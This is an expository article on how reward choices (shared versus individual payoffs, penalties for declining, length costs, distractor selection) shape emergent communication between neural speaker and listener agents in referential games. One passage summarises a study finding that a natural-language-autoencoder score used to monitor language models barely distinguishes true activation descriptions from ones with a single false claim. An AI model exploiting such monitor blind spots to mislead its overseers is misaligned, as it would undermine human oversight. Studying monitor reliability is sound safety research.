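# How Reward Design Shapes Emergent Communication in Referential Games

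## Referential games and how a reward trains two agents to communicate

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. The speaker sees a target and sends a message about it, and the listener has to work out the target from the message. Many papers call these players the sender and receiver. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists use such games to study how a communication system can arise where none existed. In most of the work discussed here, both players are neural networks that start from random settings and see no examples of language. Their only guidance is a reward, a number that depends on how the round went. The code they settle on over many thousands of rounds is their emergent language.

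### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how words can mean something by convention without anyone having met to agree on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example. A sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry so that Paul Revere knows what to do. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea, and the opposite scheme would have worked just as well if both men had used it. Lewis defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would also work, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

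The general game has a set of states of the world, a set of signals, and one right response to each state. Both players win if the response fits the state. Lewis called a perfect code, with a separate signal for each state and the right response to each signal, a signalling system. But the game has other equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. If the speaker signals at random, the listener loses nothing by ignoring the signals, and the speaker then loses nothing by continuing to signal at random. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues call this a "babbling" equilibrium in *Learning to signal*. So the fact that a good code exists does not explain how two players get to it. Lewis thought that people start from chance, agreement or whatever option stands out. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later argued that chance differences in early behaviour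 are enough, and the neural versions of the game rely on something close to his answer.

### The neural version, step by step

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, gave the game a very simple neural form: two images, one of them the target, and a message of a single symbol. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, used longer messages, and their round is a fair template for most later work:

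1. The program draws a target and several other objects, the distractors. The speaker sees only the target.
2. The speaker picks symbols one at a time from a fixed alphabet. Its network outputs a probability for each symbol, given the target and the symbols already sent, and the program samples from those probabilities. No symbol has a meaning at the start.
3. The message ends when the speaker produces a special end-of-message symbol or reaches the maximum length.
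4. The listener reads the message, compares it with each candidate object and picks one.
5. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) still uses the same shared reward of 1 or 0, but restricts the speaker to ordinary language.

Agents readily learn to win these games, but the messages they learn to send are less predictable. In the 2016 experiments, one kind of speaker, a plain network with no built-in way to compare the two images, used only two of up to 100 available symbols, and the pair still won 99% of test rounds. The two symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. Two symbols can be enough there because this speaker saw both images and the listener had only two possible answers.

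Something similar happened with the longer messages of 2018. The agents trained on 363 everyday concepts, such as cat or sofa, each described by a list of attributes, and the listener chose among five candidates. With a maximum length of two symbols, the speaker developed only 31 distinct messages, so each stood for about 11 concepts, yet accuracy on the training concepts reached 92.0%. Raising the maximum to five symbols gave 293 messages and 98.2% accuracy, and ten symbols gave 355 messages and 98.5%. Lazaridou, Hermann and their co-authors suspect that training easily gets stuck on an ambiguous code, and rough arithmetic supports this. If 363 concepts share 31 messages evenly, a random distractor has the same message as the target about 3% of the time. With four distractors, a clash occurs in roughly one round in nine, and the listener can still guess correctly in half of those, so a much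 better code raises the reward by only a few points.

### Picking from candidates, rebuilding the target, and taking several steps

All the games so far are discrimination games, in which the listener picks the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates and must name or rebuild the target itself. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) uses a typical reconstruction game, in which the speaker sees all the attributes of an object and the listener predicts the value of each one. The listener's error is an average over the attributes, and the speaker's reward is the negative of that error. The reward is therefore higher when the listener gets the colour right and the shape wrong than when it gets both wrong, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole object would be the same in both cases.

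In *ReferentialGym*, a naming scheme and software library for these games, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) point out that a reconstruction game is in effect a discrimination game whose candidates are all the possible targets. In practice, the games differ in how vague a message can be and still succeed, which in a discrimination game depends on the distractors. When the 2018 experiments replaced random distractors with objects that tend to appear alongside the target (sheep and cows for a goat, say), the agents soon reached up to 40% success, against 20% for blind guessing, by picking at random among the candidates that seemed to belong together. After that they learned more slowly than with random distractors, because they had to tell similar things apart.

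Games also differ in how many steps they take. In the basic game, the listener receives one message and must answer without sending one back. Denamganaï and Walker contrast this with games of several rounds, such as one by Evtimova and colleagues. In that game, one agent works from images and the other from written descriptions, and they exchange messages before the listener answers. A single message can also involve several steps if the listener reads it symbol by symbol and may answer before the end. The listener then needs a stopping rule, which is a policy for when to stop reading and answer, and the designer can penalize waiting.

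### How one number changes the speaker

The listener is easier to train than the speaker. Each round has a known correct answer, so the listener can be trained like any other classifier. The speaker has no correct message to learn from. Its symbols are also discrete choices, so the listener's error cannot pass back through them into the speaker's network unless a smooth approximation replaces the choice. Most researchers therefore train the speaker by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. They usually use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992.

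In words: try a message, look at the reward, and make that message more likely for that target in proportion to the reward. As a formula,

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the speaker's network, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid t)$ is the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ for target $t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid t)$ is the direction to change those numbers to make $m$ more likely. $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $B$ is a baseline, commonly the average reward over a batch of rounds.

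The rule works because, on average, it follows the gradient of the expected reward, and it doesn't require a model of how the reward is produced. For a given target $t$, the expected reward is $\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid t)\,R(m)$, where $R(m)$ is the average reward that message $m$ earns with the current listener. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum equals the average of $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid t)\,$ over the messages the speaker sends, so it can be estimated by playing rounds and averaging the updates. The estimate is noisy because a bad message sometimes wins by luck. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, recommend large batches and a baseline, which reduce the noise without changing the average direction of the update. They also add a term for entropy, the spread of the agents' choices, so that the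 speaker keeps trying alternatives instead of settling on the first message that happens to succeed.

In this formula, the log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its symbols, so every symbol gets the same multiplier. If the listener could identify the target by the third symbol and the next seven added no information, a win still reinforces all ten equally.

The reward also doesn't favour any particular assignment of symbols to targets. *Emergent Communication* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, the training loss in a Lewis game splits into two parts. One part falls as the messages carry more information about the targets, and the other falls as the speaker and listener come to interpret the messages alike. Neither part changes if two symbols are swapped throughout a code for both agents at once. There are therefore six perfect codes with three targets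 and three one-symbol messages, and 40,320 with eight of each. Longer messages allow more perfect codes, and the agents get the same reward for a perfect code whether its messages have one symbol or ten.

### A round with two targets and two symbols

The smallest version of the game, which Argiento and colleagues studied with a learning rule simpler than REINFORCE, shows how a convention starts. The targets are 1 and 2, and the symbols are A and B. The speaker has an urn for each target, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The listener has an urn for each symbol, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The speaker draws a ball from the target's urn and sends the symbol marked on it. The listener then draws a ball from that symbol's urn and guesses the target marked on it. After a win, both players return their balls and add another of the same kind to the same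 urn. After a loss, they only return them.

Suppose the first target is 2. The speaker randomly draws A, and the listener randomly draws 2 from its urn for A, so they win. These two draws had a 1/4 chance. After the win, the speaker's urn for target 2 holds two As and one B, and the listener's urn for A holds two 2s and one 1. The next time target 2 comes up, the speaker sends A with probability 2/3, and the listener responds to A by choosing 2 with probability 2/3. Counting wins with either signal, their chance of winning on target 2 has risen from 1/2 to 11/18.

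The first lucky win also affects the target that has not come up yet. If target 1 is next, the speaker still picks A or B evenly, but the listener now tends to respond to A with 2, which is wrong. The probability of winning with A is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the probability of winning with B is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the players win on target 1, there is therefore a 3/5 chance that they used B, and the win reinforces whichever signal they used. Each win makes further wins with the same code more likely, so A comes to mean 2 and B comes to mean 1. If the first win had used B instead, the code would probably have been reversed.

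Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally frequent targets, the share of wins in this process approaches 100% with probability 1, and the agents are equally likely to settle on either of the two codes. REINFORCE calculates its probabilities differently, but its first step is similar. If the speaker's scores for A and B start equal, a reward of 1 with no baseline and a step size of 1 moves the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.73.

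The guarantee does not extend to larger games. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, simulated the same urn rule, with a thousand runs of a million rounds for each size of game. The players ended up winning less than 80% of the time in 9.6% of runs with three targets, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. These failures come from a partly ambiguous code called a partial pooling equilibrium. With three targets, for example, the speaker may use one symbol for both target 1 and target 2, and the other two symbols for target 3. The players then win two rounds in three. If the speaker alone switches to a separate symbol for each target, the listener misreads one of them and the rate drops to one half, so the pair keeps the ambiguous code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that for any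 number of targets and symbols, the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the players can still end up with codes that have synonyms and shared symbols.

How well the agents learn to communicate depends a good deal on what happens after a loss. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls for a win and removed one for a loss, the share of eight-target runs in the highest band of success rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. The targets, symbols and definition of a correct answer were unchanged.

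### Brevity and speed

A reward for correct answers alone gives agents no reason to save effort, as human speakers do. Across human languages, more frequent words tend to be shorter, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, give the linguist George Zipf's own explanation, the principle of least effort. Short words are easier to produce, so people save effort when the words they say most often are short. Without this pressure, a neural speaker's messages can grow far longer than the task requires.

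The second is time. In a speed-accuracy trade-off, one gives up accuracy to answer sooner, or takes longer to answer more accurately. It arises whenever evidence comes in gradually and someone has to decide when to stop collecting it. With four equally likely targets and a message of two symbols that each halve the possibilities, a listener that answers after the first symbol is right half the time, and one that waits for the second is always right. Which policy is better depends on how much the reward penalizes delay, and a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't penalize it at all.

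### The choices a designer faces

Rita and colleagues call the reward the core element behind the structure of an emergent language, and they advise designers to pay for communicative success only, without rewarding particular linguistic features directly. Pricing effort or time goes some way beyond that advice. A charge on length does not dictate any word, but it does write the designer's preference for short messages into the game. The choices come in this order:

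1. **Who is rewarded, and for which answers.** The agents may share one reward or receive different ones, and an answer that is partly right may earn something or nothing.
2. **What message length costs.** The designer can subtract a length cost from the reward for each symbol or message sent.
3. **Whether early understanding earns anything.** An incremental reward scores the listener's prediction after every symbol, where the basic game scores only the final answer.
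4. **How much a correct answer loses by coming late.** A time-decayed reward shrinks with each step before the listener answers.

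## Choosing who is rewarded and for which answers

Under the basic reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a listener with no idea what the target is should still guess, because a wrong guess is not penalized. Changing the rewards to 1 and −1 leaves the incentive the same if the listener has to answer every time. Each reward $R$ becomes $2R - 1$, so the best strategy stays the best, and the average REINFORCE update doubles in size. (Punishing losses did help in Barrett and Zollman's urn game, but a constant shift in the payoffs affects their urn rule in a way that it does not affect REINFORCE on average.) The size of the penalty matters once the listener can decline to answer.

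### The confidence needed for a guess

Suppose a right answer pays 1, a wrong answer costs $c$ and declining costs $w$. The listener gives its best candidate a probability $p$, and we can assume for now that this probability is accurate. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, and declining earns $-w$. The listener should answer when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > -w, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c-w}{1+c}.$$

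With $c = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.45. A listener with two equally likely candidates left breaks even on average by guessing, which is better than losing 0.1 by declining. With three equally likely candidates left, a guess loses a third of a point on average, so the listener should decline. With $c = w = 0$, the threshold is zero and the listener always guesses.

| Right | Wrong | Decline | Answer when confidence exceeds |
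|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (always guess) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.725 |

A designer might raise $w$ to discourage vague messages, but this also lowers the threshold, so the listener makes more poor guesses. Once $w$ reaches $c$, the listener never declines. The threshold's effect also depends on the number of candidates. With only two, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.45 has no effect. This analysis assumes that the listener guesses once, after reading the complete message. If it can keep reading by giving up some reward, the threshold can change over time.

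The option to decline makes it harder for agents to learn from scratch. With five candidates and a speaker that still sends random symbols, the listener's confidence is 0.2. A listener that follows the 0.45 rule declines every round, and both agents lose 0.1 whatever the message was, so REINFORCE has no basis for favoring one message over another. Random exploration will produce some guesses, but these lose 0.6 on average, so the listener first learns to guess less. A reward of 1 or 0 avoids this problem because the listener keeps guessing, and its lucky correct guesses give the speaker something to learn from.

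In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) let the listener decline to choose, but their listener already knew English. The speaker was the learner, and it had to describe photographs with a vocabulary of 200 words. It received 1 if the listener chose the target and −1 if the listener chose another image. To discourage unclear utterances, the researchers added a smaller penalty for when the listener chose nothing. The listener declined whenever the highest probability it assigned to any image fell below a cutoff, which the researchers had fixed after preliminary experiments rather than having the listener learn when to decline.

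A fixed confidence cutoff may not match the payoffs. With a penalty $w$ for declining, guessing and declining have the same expected reward here when the listener's confidence is $(1-w)/2$, so a cutoff above one half would make the listener turn down guesses with positive expected reward. Similarly, if an utterance leads the listener to the right image less than $(1-w)/2$ of the time, the speaker would earn more reward on average from an utterance too garbled for the listener to act on.

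### When the speaker can stay silent

The speaker may also have something better to do than send a message. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, analysed a game in which the team earns 1 if the listener guesses the target, plus a fixed amount $u$ if the speaker acts on its own instead of signalling. With $|Z|$ equally likely targets, a silent team earns $u + 1/|Z|$, since the listener is still right by luck one time in $|Z|$. A team with a perfect code earns 1. Signalling is therefore the best strategy overall if

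$$u + \frac{1}{|Z|} < 1.$$

That condition applies to a perfect code, but agents don't start with one. Cope and McBurney prove that a partly successful code beats the best silent strategy only if the listener's accuracy, in the rounds where the speaker signals, exceeds $u + 1/|Z|$. With ten targets and $u = 0.3$, that threshold is 40%. A perfect code would then earn two and a half times as much as silence, but a pair with 35% accuracy would earn more by giving up its code and staying silent, even though blind guessing is only 10% accurate.

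The proof assumes an optimiser that compares two complete strategies and keeps the better one, but agents that learn gradually face the same obstacle. If the speaker signals slightly more often, the expected reward changes in proportion to the current accuracy minus $(u + 1/|Z|)$, so agents whose accuracy is below this threshold learn to signal less. A pair that starts out signalling all the time with no success is an exception, because it has already given up $u$ and gains from any improvement in accuracy.

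As a remedy, Cope and McBurney let the agents copy useful signals that already existed in their environment. This gave the listener a reason to respond to signals before the speaker had learned to send any. They tested the idea in a grid world where two agents had to meet on the same square to collect a resource, and some resources gave off signals. In ten reinforcement-learning runs per setting, agents that could copy one of the five resource signals reached an average reward of 11.90, against 9.84 for agents that could copy none. Rewards without copying varied so much (a standard deviation of 7.92, against 1.26 with copying) that the difference in averages is weak evidence, but copying clearly made the outcome more consistent. Agents whose signals all matched the resources' signals averaged only 8.51, probably because a listener could not tell a partner from a resource.

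### Paying for the probability given to the target

In many reconstruction games, the listener assigns a probability to every possible target instead of committing to one answer, and both agents receive the logarithm of the probability it gave the right target. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 for a probability of one, −0.69 for one half and −4.6 for one in a hundred. The listener needs no separate way to decline, because it can spread its probability over several targets. It does best on average by giving each target its true probability.

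The log-probability reward also depends on the targets the listener considers less likely. Suppose one message leaves two targets equally likely, while another leaves one target with probability one half and three others with one sixth each. The listener's best guess is right half the time in both cases, so a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one has the same average for both messages. The average log-probability reward is −0.69 for the first message and −1.24 for the second. A speaker therefore gets a higher average reward for ruling out unlikely alternatives, even if the listener's top choice stays the same.

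For this reward, the split of the training loss that *Emergent Communication* proves has a simple form. Let $\rho(x \mid m)$ be the probability that the listener gives target $x$ after message $m$. Let $\rho^*(x \mid m)$ be the probability that an ideal listener would give it, which follows from Bayes's rule and the speaker's actual use of its messages. The loss is the average reward with its sign reversed:

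$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \rho(x \mid m)\big] = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\big]}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

The decomposition comes from writing $\log \rho$ as $\log \rho^* - \log(\rho^*/\rho)$ and averaging both parts. The information term $H(X \mid M)$ is an ideal listener's remaining uncertainty about the target after receiving the message, and it is zero if each message is used for only one target. The co-adaptation term measures how far the real listener's probabilities are from the ideal ones.

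Suppose four targets are equally likely and each message narrows them to two. The information term is 0.69. If the listener gives the two remaining targets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when both should be 0.5, the co-adaptation term adds 0.51, for a total loss of 1.20. Training the listener better can remove the 0.51, but only the speaker can reduce the 0.69. The speaker can also reduce the co-adaptation term by choosing messages that its current listener interprets well.

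The researchers then tested how each term affects generalisation, which is success with objects the agents had not seen in training. They built a world of one million objects, with six attributes of ten values each, and trained the agents on 4,000 of them. To measure the two terms, they froze the speaker and trained a new listener on its messages until it stopped improving. They used the new listener's remaining loss to estimate the information term, and the original listener's additional loss above that to estimate the co-adaptation term.

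The information term soon fell to nearly zero for both training objects and new ones, so the speaker had developed an unambiguous code. The co-adaptation term, which is higher when the two agents agree less, kept falling for the training objects but rose for the new ones.

When the researchers varied the weight of the co-adaptation term in the speaker's loss, accuracy on new objects was about 15 percentage points lower without the term than with the usual equal weights. A speaker trained only to be unambiguous can give every object an unrelated label. The co-adaptation term also trains it to suit a listener that is still learning, which favors messages that are easy to learn.

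The problem arose because the listener had memorised the training objects, which in turn affected the speaker. In another experiment, the researchers reset the listener after every update of the speaker and retrained it until its performance on a separate validation set stopped improving. Accuracy on new objects rose from 58% to 95%. They measured accuracy with an additional listener, trained in the same careful way for every condition, so the improvement comes from the language and not just from a better listener. The languages also became more compositional, meaning that similar objects had more similar messages. The correlation between object similarity and message similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39.

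Resetting the listener so often takes a lot of computation. Two ordinary changes to its network, adding weight decay and removing layer normalisation, brought accuracy to 87% without any resets. With photographs, the gain was largest when data were scarce. Agents trained on a hundredth of ImageNet, a large image collection, improved from 51% to 64%, while those trained on all of it improved from 96% to 98%. The reward was the same with and without the resets, so poor generalisation alone is not evidence of a badly chosen reward.

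### What a choice of candidates leaves out

A speaker and listener can win most rounds of a discrimination game with an ambiguous code, as they did with 31 messages for 363 concepts. Suppose a speaker has 50 messages for 1,000 targets, and each message covers 20 targets. With this same code, the listener's success rate depends on which candidates it must choose between. It succeeds 5% of the time if it must name the exact target, about 99% with one random distractor, and about 92% with nine random distractors. If all nine distractors share the target's message, success falls to 10%.

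The choice of distractors therefore determines which mistakes lower the reward. Liu and colleagues kept their payoffs fixed and trained some speakers with distractors that resembled the target, either in appearance or in their captions. In the main comparison, average utterance length rose from 9.0 words to between 10.0 and 10.3, and the utterances became more fluent. Accuracy improved less reliably, ranging from 80% to 86%, compared with 81% after training with random distractors. Liu and colleagues tested the speakers on easier distractors than the similar ones used in training, which gave the extra detail less chance to help.

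Rebuilding the target is not always a stricter test, because the designer also decides how much credit to give a near miss. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a reconstruction game with partial credit. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained on activations, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces while processing a conversation. The first model describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Their score depends on how closely the rebuilt list points in the same direction as the original, and does not measure whether the description is true.

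To monitor language models with these descriptions, people need to tell true descriptions from false ones. Denamganaï tested whether one released pair of models could help with this. The second model turned each candidate description into an activation, and Denamganaï ranked the candidates by how similar their activations were to the real one. The true description ranked above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above versions with a single claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from chance.

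Denamganaï calls the first ability identification and the second discrimination. In referential-game terms, both tests are discrimination games, one with easy distractors and one with very hard ones. The size of the errors explains the gap. A rival description with one false claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Even an accurate light paraphrase added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim. A pair trained on this score therefore gains little from getting one such detail right.

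The experiment is better evidence about the score than about what a human reader could do. The "true" candidate was the first model's own description, which Denamganaï assumed to be true. A person given that description could spot the changed word immediately but would still not know which version was correct. The results also come from a single pair of models. The proposed solution is to add a term to the training score that compares true descriptions with closely matched false ones, which would heavily penalize small factual errors.

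Using candidates that are hard to tell apart does not determine what a message means, because agents can still win by describing pixel statistics, and they can win even if they attach different meanings to the same message.

### Shared and individual rewards

In all these games, the speaker does better when the listener answers correctly. If the agents want different outcomes, an accurate message may hurt the speaker. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where the speaker knows the value of some quantity and the listener acts on the speaker's message.

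In a simple version, the speaker knows a number $t$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the listener to choose $t$. The listener wants to choose $t + b$. Each loses the square of the difference between the number chosen and the number it wants. If the listener believed the speaker's reports, it would add $b$ to them, so the speaker would do better to report $t - b$. The listener would learn to correct for that and the speaker would have to shift its reports further, so a code that reveals $t$ exactly cannot last.

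A vaguer code can be stable. With $b = 0.1$, the speaker can send "low" when $t$ is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The listener's best choice is the midpoint of the range plus $b$, which is 0.45 after "low" and 0.95 after "high". These choices are equally far from 0.7, so a speaker with a smaller $t$ prefers the result of "low", one with a larger $t$ prefers the result of "high", and neither has a reason to lie. With $b = 0.01$ the code can have up to seven such ranges, and once $b$ reaches 0.25 no informative code is stable.

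Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium in effect reports only the range in which the value lies. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the most informative equilibrium becomes more useful to the listener as the two agents' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof.

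In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two learning agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other did. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. In some conditions they saw each other's proposals, and in others they could send strings of arbitrary symbols. These strings were a form of cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty, don't bind the sender and can't be checked. Selfish agents each received the value of their own share, while "prosocial" agents each received the combined value of both shares.

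Exchanging non-binding symbols (cheap talk) did not help the selfish agents. They obtained 75% of the highest possible joint value with symbols alone and 77% with no communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. They could negotiate when they saw each other's proposals, which were binding, and they obtained 87% with both proposals and symbols. The prosocial agents obtained 99% with symbols and 95% with no communication.

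The gap between 95% and 99% is small because a pair with a shared reward can do well by a crude rule, such as letting one agent take everything it values at all. The messages themselves are more informative. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the agents' private item values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, the classifiers correctly predicted 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first agent's. A baseline without messages scored about 20%. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although the rules gave both the same abilities. For selfish pairs, the figures were close to the baseline, at 21% for the first agent and 25% for the second.

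Cao and colleagues consider the selfish agents' failure to communicate consistent with Crawford and Sobel's theory. But the theory allows vague communication when the conflict of interest is mild, so the failure could reflect the difficulty of learning as well as the incentives. Cao and colleagues also suspect that their design contributed, because the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations and so could not punish each other for misleading messages.

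Selfish agents can also exploit a known turn limit or a prosocial partner. When the limit was always ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, because the second had to accept or receive nothing. The researchers removed this advantage by choosing a random limit between four and ten turns. They also trained a selfish agent with a community of ten partners, one of them prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and saw only proposals, it took 81% of the value available to it from the prosocial partner. With name tags that let it recognise its partners, it took 96%. Rewarding an agent for the joint result can therefore leave it open to exploitation by a partner rewarded only for its own result.

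The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports another failure of cheap talk between self-interested agents, in games where individual and collective interests conflict over many steps. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), however, finds that agents with partly opposed interests can learn to communicate through standard algorithms. It uses a modified speaker-listener game that can range from cooperation to competition. The amount of communication was proportional to the degree of cooperation, which fits Crawford and Sobel's prediction, and communication emerged only when both agents benefited. The paper also separates communication from manipulation. This distinction matters because a message that changes the listener's behaviour may help only the speaker.

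The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study in which agents competed with no common goal. When teams compete, by contrast, teammates still share a reward, and a speaker gains by informing its listener better than the rival speaker informs the other listener. According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), Liang and colleagues found that competition between teams improved both performance and the communication protocols.

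## Charging the speaker for message length

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained without a penalty on message length used nearly the longest messages available, and used the very longest for the things they referred to most often.

### Codes near the maximum length

Their reconstruction game had 1,000 inputs with no attributes, like entries in a word list. The inputs' frequencies followed a power law, as word frequencies do. The most frequent input came up in 13% of rounds, the second most frequent came up half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. The speaker wrote each message in an alphabet that included an end symbol, and the program cut messages off at 30 symbols. The listener read the whole message before answering. Both agents were LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one symbol at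 a time and update an internal state at each step. The training loss was the negative log of the probability that the listener assigned to the correct input.

Chaabouni and colleagues analysed only runs with an accuracy above 99%, counting every input equally. If inputs were weighted by how often they appeared, a pair that failed on all of the 500 rarest would still score about 91%.

With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by input frequency. The shortest possible code would have averaged 2.29, and the 1,000 most frequent English words average 3.68 letters. Frequent inputs also tended to have longer messages than rare ones, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. When the message lengths were shuffled among the inputs 100,000 times, the agents' own assignment gave a longer average than virtually every shuffle for alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols. With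 1,000 symbols, nearly all messages were at the maximum length, so length no longer varied with frequency.

The messages were also long when all inputs were equally frequent, so the power law does not explain their length. Much of the extra length came from repeating the same symbol many times in a row.

### Where the preference for length comes from

To find out which agent was responsible for the long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues examined speakers and listeners before training. The 90 untrained speakers chose among their symbols with equal probability. With five symbols, such a speaker stops after about five symbols on average. Trained speakers with the same alphabet averaged 27, so the preference for length arose during training.

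The researchers then gave 50 untrained listeners messages from four sources: trained speakers, random typing, the shortest possible code and human languages. For each source, they measured how much a listener's internal state differed from one message to another. The trained speakers' messages produced the largest differences, so they were the easiest to tell apart, even for an untrained listener. A speaker therefore benefits from sending long messages.

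This explains why messages are long in general better than it explains the reversed order. The speaker may have had more practice in training at making messages for frequent inputs distinct, but the experiment doesn't test that. Chaabouni and colleagues also tested only LSTMs and left other kinds of network to later work.

### The shortest possible code

The figure of 2.29 comes from a formula. Let $a$ be the number of symbols, including the end symbol, and let $r$ be an input's frequency rank. The shortest code gives that input a message of length

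$$\ell_r = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{k=1}^{n} (a-1)^{k-1} \ge r\Big\}.$$

A message of length $k$ has $k-1$ ordinary symbols followed by the end symbol, so there are $(a-1)^{k-1}$ messages of that length. The formula gives the shortest message to the most frequent input and moves on to longer messages as inputs become less frequent. If the alphabet has two ordinary symbols, X and Y, plus the end symbol, there is one message of length 1 (the end symbol alone), two of length 2 (X and Y, each followed by the end symbol) and four of length 3. Seven inputs then get messages of lengths 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With 40 symbols, 1,000 inputs can all have messages of length 3 or less.

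Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2015), in *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation*, show that if a frequent input has a longer message than a rare one, swapping their messages always lowers the average length. The saving is the difference in probability times the difference in length. If the seven inputs follow the same power law as before, the shortest code averages 1.91 symbols per round, while the same seven messages assigned in the opposite order average 2.75.

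The shortest code has no redundancy, so if noise changes an X to a Y anywhere in a seven-input message, the listener receives a valid message for a different input. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues point out that shortening a code conflicts with protecting it against noise. The agents in these experiments had a noiseless channel, so they lost nothing by dropping redundant symbols, but a designer with a noisy channel might not want the shortest code.

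### What a length cost did

Chaabouni and colleagues then added a length cost to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,|m|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the original loss, $|m|$ is the number of symbols in the message, and $\alpha$ is the cost of each symbol. Because $\mathcal{L}$ is a negative log-probability, an extra symbol is worth its cost if it multiplies the listener's probability for the right input by more than $e^\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, that factor is 1.65. (Each round has only one message here. In maze navigation, where agents may send many, researchers have charged per message instead.)

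With 40 symbols and $\alpha = 0.5$, the average message length fell from 29.4 to 7.22. Messages now got longer as inputs became less frequent, but only across the 40 most frequent inputs. The rest had messages of roughly similar length. The code was still about twice as long as English. In a separate test with 1,000 symbols, $\alpha = 1$ brought the code close to the shortest possible, but the researchers could not train agents to communicate at larger values.

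Even moderate length penalties slowed learning and reduced the number of successful runs, and the number fell further as $\alpha$ rose. The published message lengths are averages over successful runs only, so they don't show how often the penalty prevented agents from developing a code at all.

Communication can fail at high length penalties even when a good code would have a lower total loss than silence. With 1,000 symbols, a speaker that sends only the end symbol leaves the listener with an average loss of about 5.2, while a perfect code needs an average of 0.87 more symbols per message. The perfect code therefore has the lower total loss until $\alpha$ reaches about 6, so any failure at $\alpha$ between 1 and 6 reflects the difficulty of finding a good code.

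Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, offer another explanation for the long messages. With 39 ordinary symbols, each additional position multiplies the number of possible messages by 39, so about 97% of allowed messages have the maximum length. They prove that the usual objective is equivalent to one that assumes in advance that all messages are equally likely, which makes the maximum length by far the most likely. A length cost reverses this only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\log(a-1)$.

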